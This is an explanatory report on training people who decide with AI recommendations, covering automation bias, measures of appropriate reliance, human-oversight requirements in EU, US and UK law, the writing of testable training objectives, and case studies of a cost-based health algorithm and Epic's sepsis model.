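# What people who decide with AI must be trained to do: spot unreliable output, read uncertainty and record disagreement

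## The user's task and the ways it goes wrong

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person decides. Benefits agencies, hospitals, police forces and employers work this way, and they usually keep a person involved to catch the system's mistakes. The *user* is the person who sees the system's output and makes or approves the decision. The *provider* is the organisation that builds or supplies the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. A decision is *consequential* if it has a legal, financial, medical, safety or similarly serious effect on someone.

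Researchers and regulators call the user's job human oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, defines it as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce risk. For oversight to work, the person needs enough power over the system to change what happens, enough access to the facts, and intentions that suit the role. Training can't give users that power, but it can help a good deal with access to the facts, because a user who has the whole file but doesn't know what to look for is barely better off than one without it.

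### What the user does

The user's task depends on the form of the output. A risk score reduces a case to a number or a category. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, so they had to judge whether the category fitted the suspect. They often went along with it, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions.

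Generated text is harder to check. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) hypothesises that when a large language model gives a physician a diagnosis with fluent reasons, checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis alone, whereas a radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it. This would fit the review's one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, by now an old model, had a median score of 76%, not measurably different from the 74% of those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

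An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and then reports on it. Suppose an agent reports that it has matched a month of invoices to payments and found no discrepancies. The user sees only this report. To approve the work responsibly, the user has to check some of the invoices or the log of the agent's actions, because the report can be well written even if the work was done badly. Langer and colleagues say that highly autonomous agents need oversight, and they list how to organise it as an open question.

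The following sections use an invented example of a risk score. A benefits agency receives 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. A fraud score flags 40 of the fraudulent claims and 95 of the 950 honest ones. One flagged claim reaches a caseworker. The flag amounts to a recommendation to stop the payment and refer the claim to investigators, and she must decide whether to follow it or pay the claim. She has the claimant's file, but nothing in front of her shows whether this claim is one of the 40 fraudulent ones or one of the 95 honest ones.

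### Four outcomes

The advice is correct or wrong, and the user accepts it or *overrides* it, which means taking a decision that departs from the recommendation. That gives four outcomes:

| The advice | The user | On a flagged benefits claim | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | accepts it | stops payment on a fraudulent claim | Appropriate reliance |
| Correct | overrides it | pays a fraudulent claim | Under-reliance |
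| Wrong | accepts it | stops payment on an honest claim | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | overrides it | pays an honest claim | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition but notes that the literature has not settled the term. Schemmer and colleagues, whose work *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) discusses at length, use a stricter definition, which requires the user to tell correct advice from wrong advice and act on the difference. Under that definition, a caseworker who overrides one flag in five at random is not relying on the advice appropriately, even when an override happens to spare an honest claimant.

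Neither how often users agree with the system nor how often their decisions are right shows whether they can tell its good advice from its bad. Suppose a system gives correct advice in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One user accepts everything and gets 90 decisions right. Another catches six of the ten errors but also overrides six pieces of correct advice, and gets 90 right as well. Their accuracy is the same, even though the first user would accept every error the system makes. Agreement rates can also hide differences between users. Two users who each override the system ten times both agree with it 90% of the time, but if one overrides exactly the ten wrong cases and the other overrides ten correct ones, the first gets 100 decisions right and the second gets 80.

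Agreement also doesn't show why the user agreed. The user may have reached the same answer independently, in which case the advice had no effect. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed their category for a mammogram after seeing AI output did so for a fairly even mix of reasons: some changes came after the AI pointed to a finding they had overlooked, some came because they trusted it more than their own first judgement, and some had no clear reason. The European Data Protection Supervisor treats the Durham officers' habit of following the tool as a classic case of deference to a machine. It may well have been, but frequent agreement alone can't establish that, since a good tool and a good officer would also agree frequently.

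Most researchers therefore ask participants for a decision before showing them the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, and researchers have used it to build formulas for measuring reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow the AI from how well they tell cases apart, which a single score would combine.

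The separation matters because an intervention can easily change how much people rely on AI without improving how well they tell correct advice from wrong. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance compared with one that recommended an answer, whether the AI performed well or badly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong. A training course could produce the same pattern, and anyone who looked only at overall appropriate reliance would judge it a success.

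### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, without adequate checking. The term and its division into two forms come from research on pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive without verifying it or despite contrary signs, and omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. Our caseworker makes a commission error if she stops an honest claimant's payment because of the flag. Her agency makes an omission error whenever someone approves a fraudulent claim because the score didn't flag it.

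Skitka and her group measured both forms with 80 students on a simulated flight task, half of them with a monitoring aid. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong directive, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Someone who looked only at the totals would have rightly concluded that the aid helped, but would have missed the new kind of error that came with it. The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, so general scepticism about a system evidently doesn't ensure that people check the case at hand.

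Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a wrong acceptance counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available to the user. They call the bias weak if the user never consults that evidence and strong if the user sees it and follows the system anyway. Suppose a system wrongly flags someone's declared income and a caseworker stops the payment. Her bias is weak if she never opened the payslips, and strong if she opened them and saw that they matched the declared income. If nothing in the file contradicts the flag, more diligence would not have prevented her error, and it would be unfair to mark her down for it. The paper also excludes errors that come from an unreasonable workload.

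People can also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. After seeing an algorithm err, they start to discount it, even where it outperforms them. A course containing only cautionary tales could plausibly produce this aversion.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that people cite most readily for automation bias in medicine. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. They believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, but the experiment used no working AI. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers planted 12 wrong suggestions among the remaining 40. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America press release,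 *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience of the readers | Number | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups perform almost identically when the suggestions are correct, but their results diverge when the suggestions are wrong. Even the very experienced readers then get fewer than half right.

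It's unclear exactly how much of the drop the suggestions caused. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reported that the researchers acknowledged they had no comparison with reading without AI, so the readers might have misread some of those mammograms anyway. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. The result is good evidence that radiologists at every level are susceptible to the AI's suggestions, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often a hospital should expect this to happen.

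Later studies made the missing comparison, on a small scale. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

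People seem to find it harder to question a missing flag than a wrong one. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, on 60 cases, first unaided and then six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. On the AI's 14 false alarms, the share they rightly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Ten readers and a test set deliberately loaded with errors are weak evidence for a general rule. The result is still worrying for the benefits agency, because learning to question flags does not teach a caseworker to find fraud among the unflagged claims.

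Researchers have long disputed whether training can prevent automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded from the studies then available that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Physicians in Lahore who had completed an AI course still reasoned worse when a language model gave them erroneous advice. Both findings concern training in general, and a fairer test starts with the specific things a user must be able to do.

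### Five competences

The caseworker has to do five things in a fixed order. First, before she can make sense of a flag, she has to know the score's *intended purpose* (the use, population and conditions for which the provider designed and tested it) and where it tends to fail. Second, when she opens a claim, she has to recognise signs that the output for it is unreliable. Third, she has to interpret the uncertainty by judging how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent, given that the score catches 40 of 50 frauds but also flags 95 honest people. Fourth, she uses that judgement to decide whether to override the score. Fifth, she records what the score recommended, what she decided and why.

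Practitioners have drawn up similar lists. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an opinion piece by Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, proposes that residents learn to question the data behind a model, to tell a score from a probability, and to write one line every time they overrule the model or its reading replaces theirs. He argues that after a year those lines show where the tool fails in that department, which no published validation study can do.

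To find out whether training works, trainers need to turn each item on a list like this into a *training objective*, a statement of what a trained person can do, under which conditions and to what standard. "Understands automation bias" doesn't meet that definition. "Given a claim file that contradicts the flag, finds the contradiction before deciding" comes much closer, but it still lacks a standard, such as how many contradictions the person must find in a given number of files.

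## What laws and standards expect users to be able to do

Several recent laws, regulations and guidelines list what a person who oversees AI must know or be able to do, and together they touch on all five competences. A benefits agency could draw on these lists for its caseworkers' training objectives, but would not find a pass mark in any of them. Because of this, and because the duties fall on organisations, a caseworker can be badly prepared without anyone having clearly broken a rule.

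### The EU AI Act

The longest list is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, a category that includes certain systems used in employment, education and law enforcement. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers have to supply such a system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to do five things:

- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
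- (b) remain aware that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Points (a) to (d) roughly cover the first four competences, from knowing the system's limits to overriding it. Point (e) makes most sense for a machine or a continuous process. A caseworker can refuse to follow a fraud flag, but she is unlikely to have a button that switches the score off. The list does not mention recording disagreement.

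Legally, the list is a requirement on the provider's design, although it reads like a description of a competent user. Suppose the provider of the fraud score knows that the score performs badly for self-employed claimants but leaves this out of the documentation. Caseworkers could not then properly understand the score's limitations, and the provider would have failed to meet Article 14. If the provider explains the weakness clearly and the caseworker never reads the explanation, the provider has probably met the requirement. Providers have to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives them some room to argue about how much explanation is enough.

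The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It doesn't define competence. The obvious reading is that it means the abilities in Article 14, but deployers have to infer this and then work out what "necessary" means for each job.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before a deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. However, the Act contains no measure of how well they must check.

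Article 4 is broader and covers providers and deployers of all AI systems. It used to require them to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and stated that they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers said the earlier duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, takes the new wording to mean that organisations should document their training but need not certify anyone's competence. It also notes that the stricter Article 26(2) remains in place for high-risk systems.

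The duties in Articles 14 and 26 remain in place but don't apply yet. The same regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Until December 2027, Article 4 is the only one of the three that binds anyone, and it is also the weakest. It does give the European AI Board, which represents the member states, the job of recommending common objectives for AI literacy, which could become the nearest thing to an EU syllabus.

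### US federal agencies and the NIST framework

Memorandum M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025 by OMB, the White House budget office, places a firmer duty on US federal agencies. For high-impact AI, they must provide "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that operators can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training must be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it, so a general course about AI is not enough. M-25-21 is the only binding text discussed here that requires operators to be assessed as well as trained.

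Agencies had 365 days to document that they follow these practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the training requirement after determining in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency could argue that a fraud flag doesn't qualify if caseworkers examine every claim thoroughly and treat the flag as one hint among several. But the flag surely qualifies if they routinely stop the payment whenever they see one. Whether the agency must train its caseworkers therefore depends partly on how they already behave, which the agency may not know. OMB reduces this problem by listing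 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact unless an official argues otherwise in writing.

Other US organisations can use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the federal standards institute NIST published in January 2023. Under one of its items, organisations define, assess and document their processes for making operators proficient with a system's performance and trustworthiness, but each organisation decides what counts as proficiency.

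### Tests of whether a person was really involved

California and the UK address users' competence indirectly. Both regulate important decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement, so both need a test for such involvement.

California's privacy regulations set three conditions for a person to count as involved in an automated decision. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. A company whose recruiters approve an applicant ranking that they don't know how to interpret is therefore still subject to the rules on automated decisions. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't cover public bodies, such as a state benefits agency.

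In the UK, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out five criteria for the person involved. The ICO was the country's data protection regulator, and the page is a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making. Under the draft, the person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can still change the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
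- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement.

The draft treats approving or refusing a benefit as a significant decision. Suppose a British caseworker stops payment whenever she sees a flag, without knowing what the score can and can't detect. On the ICO's reading, her agency has probably made a solely automated decision, even though she signed it. The agency must then give the claimant the safeguards listed in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026): information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Whoever carries out the human intervention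 also needs training on the system's capabilities and limitations, relevant technological developments, and risks such as bias and discrimination.

Poor training can therefore change an agency's legal position in the UK, which is arguably a stronger incentive than a general duty to promote literacy. The ICO's draft assessment of the guidance's impact (2026) cites evidence that organisations don't yet apply the idea consistently.

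The guidance does not seem to be final. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer, but there was no sign of it by early October. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as announced in DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Courts will have to take into account the statutory code on AI and automated decisions, but Mondaq doesn't expect it to take effect before 2027.

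A new Colorado law gives people affected by automated decisions a right to a competent reviewer. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), includes a right to request "meaningful human review" after an automated system contributes to an adverse decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

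The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), as introduced, defined that review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override, must consider the available primary evidence, must have enough information to understand the output's intended use and material limitations, and must not "default to the system output". Legislators amended the bill before passing it, so these requirements show what they first intended and may differ from the final wording. The introduced version also excluded activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so it might not have covered our fraud score at all.

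Colorado's clause about not defaulting to the output concerns behaviour, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only awareness of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since Skitka's students underrated their automated aid and still mostly followed its wrong directives. But the Colorado clause would be hard to enforce from ordinary records, because frequent agreement with a score doesn't prove deference. To prove it, the agency would have to include cases in which it knows the score is wrong.

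### The lists side by side

The table sorts the items in each text by competence. A dash means that the list has no item on that competence.

| Text | Purpose and limits | Signs of unreliable output | Uncertainty | Overriding | Recording | Legal force and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4) | Understand capacities and limitations | Detect anomalies and unexpected performance; remain aware of automation bias | Interpret output correctly | Disregard, override or reverse output; stop the system | – | Binds providers of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
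| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | "Necessary competence", without details | – | – | Authority | – | Binds deployers of high-risk systems from the same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | General AI literacy, at no specific level | – | – | – | – | Binds providers and deployers; present wording in force since 27 July 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Training specific to the system and its use | Manage the associated risks | Interpret output | Act on output | – | Binds federal agencies; 365 days to comply from 3 April 2025 |
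| NIST framework | Proficiency with performance and trustworthiness | – | – | – | – | Voluntary; January 2023 |
| California privacy regulations | – | Analyse output together with other relevant information | Know how to interpret and use output | Authority to make or change the decision | – | Bind businesses; compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189, as introduced | Information on intended use and material limitations | Consider primary evidence | – | Authority to override; no defaulting to the output | – | Act due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
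| UK ICO draft guidance | Understand logic, limitations and risks | Take relevant data and factors into account | Understand outputs | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | The organisation keeps a record of the person's involvement | Draft of 31 March 2026, not binding |

The laws and standards best cover knowing the system's limits and being able to override it. The entries under uncertainty fit only loosely, since they all concern interpreting or understanding output in general and none mentions probabilities or error rates. A caseworker who knows that a flag means "refer this claim to the investigators" could say they interpret it correctly without knowing how often flags are wrong.

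The recording column is nearly empty, and none of the lists requires a user to give reasons for an override. The ICO comes closest, advising organisations to record how a person took part in the decision. A note that the caseworker opened the file and paid the claim might well satisfy that without explaining why she disagreed with the flag. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, but these need not contain her reasoning either. M-25-21 requires an official who waives the training requirement to justify this in writing, but does not require the same of an operator who overrides the AI.

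None of the lists sets a measurable pass mark. They use words like "necessary", "sufficient" and "suitably", and Article 4 expressly does not require any particular level. M-25-21 requires an assessment, but an agency could presumably meet that requirement by giving its operators a short quiz on the system's manual and passing everyone.

At present the deployer chooses the number, and it also pays for the training and loses staff time whenever someone fails. There are reasonable grounds for not setting a single number in law. A radiologist who misses a cancer and a caseworker who delays a payment make errors with very different consequences, so the same number would not suit both, and the law can hardly list every occupation and every system.

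### From a legal phrase to a training objective

Robert Mager, an American writer on instruction, popularised the three-part training objective in the 1960s. The parts are a performance that other people can observe, the conditions (the materials, time and help available) and the standard for passing.

The phrase in Article 14(4)(a) about properly understanding a system's limitations has none of the three. "Understand" isn't a performance, since nobody can watch a caseworker understand something. Changing it to "lists the limitations of the fraud score" would give trainers something they can test, but it would be the wrong test, because a caseworker could memorise the list and still follow a flag on a claim where those limitations apply.

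For example, the provider might have designed and tested the score for claimants with regular wages, and warned in its instructions that the score is unreliable for self-employed people and for anyone whose household changed in the last three months. A caseworker who understands this notices when a flagged claim belongs to one of those groups and takes the warning into account. So she needs to be able to pick out the claims that fall outside the score's intended purpose and name the limitation that applies to each.

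The test conditions should resemble the job. If caseworkers can see the provider's instructions at work, they should have them in the test too, or the test measures memory. They should get about as much time per claim as on a normal day. The trainer should not reveal how many claims fall outside the intended purpose, because caseworkers aren't told the number at work, and one who knows there are eight will keep looking until she has found eight.

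The standard needs two figures. If it were only "finds at least seven of the eight claims outside the intended purpose", a caseworker could pass by marking every claim in the pile. She must also leave most of the ordinary claims alone. That second figure covers the other half of the legal phrase, the system's capacities, since someone who thinks that the score works for nobody hasn't understood it any better than someone who thinks that it works for everybody. Put together, the objective becomes:

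> The caseworker receives the provider's instructions, 20 flagged claims she has not seen before, and the time she would normally have for them. She picks out the claims that fall outside the score's intended purpose and names the relevant limitation for each. She identifies at least seven of the eight, with the correct limitation, and wrongly picks out no more than one of the other twelve.

The figures in this objective are invented, and no law supplies better ones. An agency should choose its own by comparing the harm each kind of mistake could do. If a caseworker misses a claim outside the intended purpose, she may stop an honest person's payment because of a score that was not valid for that person. If she wrongly flags an ordinary claim, she may discount a useful warning, or the agency may lose time on an extra check. An agency that considers the first mistake much worse could require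 caseworkers to catch all eight and allow two or three false alarms. It should record its reasons so that it can defend the figures to a court or an auditor, and so that nobody quietly lowers them when too many people fail.

The same method works on the phrase about remaining aware of automation bias, but it changes the meaning more. A trainer can't observe awareness, so the objective has to describe an action that awareness should lead to, such as opening the payslips before accepting a flag about undeclared income. A caseworker might do that out of habit, without having heard of automation bias. The claimant would be just as well served, although a lawyer might object that this isn't literally what the Act requires.

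Training can't supply some items, such as the authority to change the decision, which California, Colorado and the ICO all include. A caseworker could score 20 out of 20 on the test, but if her manager reversed every override, the agency would still fail the ICO's criteria.

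## Knowing what a system was designed for and where its limits lie

A caseworker needs to know what the fraud score was designed for to recognize claims that fall outside that purpose. She should learn this before she sees any scores, because once she sees a flag, it affects how she judges the claim. The table lists six questions she should be able to answer, with invented answers for our fraud score.

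| Question | Answer for the fraud score | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| What quantity does it predict? | Whether investigators would find fraud, going by past investigations | Instructions for use |
| For whom did the provider test it? | Claimants with regular wages | Instructions for use, model card |
| Which inputs does it need? | Wage records, and household details that have not changed for three months | Instructions for use |
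| How often is it wrong? | It misses 10 of 50 fraudulent claims and flags 95 of 950 honest ones | Local validation report |
| Which version is running? | The version that the agency tested | Release notes |
| Which decisions does it not support? | Ordering a repayment, or prosecuting the claimant | Instructions for use |

The instructions for use are the provider's manual, which the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow. A model card is a short description of a model's training data, test results and known weaknesses. A system card is a longer version that AI companies publish for their large general-purpose models. A local validation report describes a test the deployer ran on its own cases, so it is the only one of these documents that covers this agency's claimants.

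To produce a useful local report, the agency has to investigate a sample of the claims that the score did not flag, as well as those it did. If it investigates only the flagged claims, it will find 40 frauds and never learn about the other ten.

When an answer is missing, the caseworker should ask whoever is responsible for the system in her agency, who can ask the provider. Until she gets an answer, she should treat the gap as a limitation. If nobody can tell her whether the provider tested the score on self-employed people, she should decide a self-employed person's claim from the file and give the flag no weight. If the error rates are missing, the agency can measure them by running the score on claims without showing caseworkers the results. If nobody knows what the score predicts, the agency shouldn't use it for consequential decisions, because caseworkers can't make up for that by being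 careful.

### What pathologists wanted to know

Medical users ask for much the same information. For *Hello AI* (2019), a Google team interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the system's general strengths and limitations, its medical point of view (such as whether it tends to grade cancers severely) and what its designers had optimised it to do. They compared this to what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague grades severely can allow for it.

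The team then tried to write training material that answered these questions, but often couldn't (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*). Pathologists wanted to know how the system performed on specific difficult cases, such as crushed tissue, but the developers had no figures because nobody had labelled those cases. Knowledge of the system's odd behaviour was scattered among the engineers. For example, it might mark half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do.

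Standard accuracy figures didn't help much either. Pathologists didn't know how often they went wrong on the same kinds of case, so they couldn't tell when the system was more likely to be right. The team therefore compared the system with unassisted pathologists and turned the result into advice. If a pathologist was unsure between the two lowest grades and the AI suggested the lower one, the advice was to consider its suggestion carefully, because pathologists tended to grade such cancers too high. In a survey after the study, participants named this advice as the most useful part of the material. A benefits agency could similarly advise its staff to give a flag little weight if the file looks fine to them and the household changed last month.

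This is good evidence about what experts want, but weaker evidence about what improves their decisions. The 20 pathologists who received the material agreed with specialists more often with the AI than without it, but they all had the material, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from it. In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) still saw a lack of understanding of how to introduce AI systems to people without a technical background.

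### When the score predicts the wrong quantity

A system can learn to predict only what is in its training data, and often nobody has recorded the thing that matters. Designers then choose a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. The system may predict the proxy very well and still be a poor guide to the decision.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. In the health system it studied, patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for enrolment, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th. The programme was meant for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

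The system predicted cost well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had more difficulty getting care and less trust in the people providing it. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. In a simulated selection that removed this gap, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

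A user could find the problem only by comparing what the score predicts, which is cost, with what the programme is for. Checking how accurately the algorithm predicted cost would have revealed nothing wrong. Looking for race among the inputs wouldn't have helped either, because the algorithm didn't use it.

The researchers also trained new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the quantity to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The second algorithm was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but both predicted either outcome reasonably well, so a better proxy was available.

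Doctors saw information from the patients' records alongside the original score and could have corrected it, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same score would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors' judgement doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Still, it would be unwise to assume that someone who can see a patient's file will notice a bad proxy unprompted.

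Training can give users something specific to check. A doctor who knows that the score predicts cost can ask whether a patient might cost less than their illness suggests, perhaps because they live far from a clinic. Our fraud score also relies on a proxy, because it learned from past investigations. If investigators used to concentrate on one housing estate, the data will include few cases of fraud from elsewhere, and the score may flag claims mainly because they come from that estate. The caseworker should ask whether a flagged claim shows signs of fraud or just resembles the claims that people used to investigate.

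### When the people or the data differ

A score that predicts the right quantity can also fail because the cases differ from those the provider tested it on. In sepsis prediction, this can be hard to distinguish from a proxy problem, in which the score predicts a stand-in for the right quantity.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of health records software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

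At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, so its alerts rarely gave clinicians information they needed.

Researchers often summarise such a model's performance by its area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

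In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says one reason for the tool's lower accuracy at Michigan was how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh's team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from Epic's use of a proxy for sepsis, which makes the study weaker evidence about differences between patients than people often assume.

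Later work isolates the local differences better. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version beat the first at all four, but its results varied a good deal:

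| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | Sepsis cases that began before a reliable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20.0% |

Suppose a nurse moves from Emory to Michigan. At Emory, she could reasonably have learned to regard a score of 20 as fairly low. At Michigan, the hospital would have to set its alert threshold below 20 to catch even 60% of cases. Nothing on her screen would show her that the score's meaning had changed.

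The last column concerns inputs. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, almost a third of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and without a blood count, so the model had no reliable score for them. A clinician who doesn't know this limit could easily take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) show in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* what a local validation report can contain. They ran the model's second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, for over five months and 198,494 visits before deciding whether to use it. For sepsis within the next eight hours, its AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The overall AUC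 ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. A clinician in intensive care who heard only the highest of these figures would expect far too much of the model.

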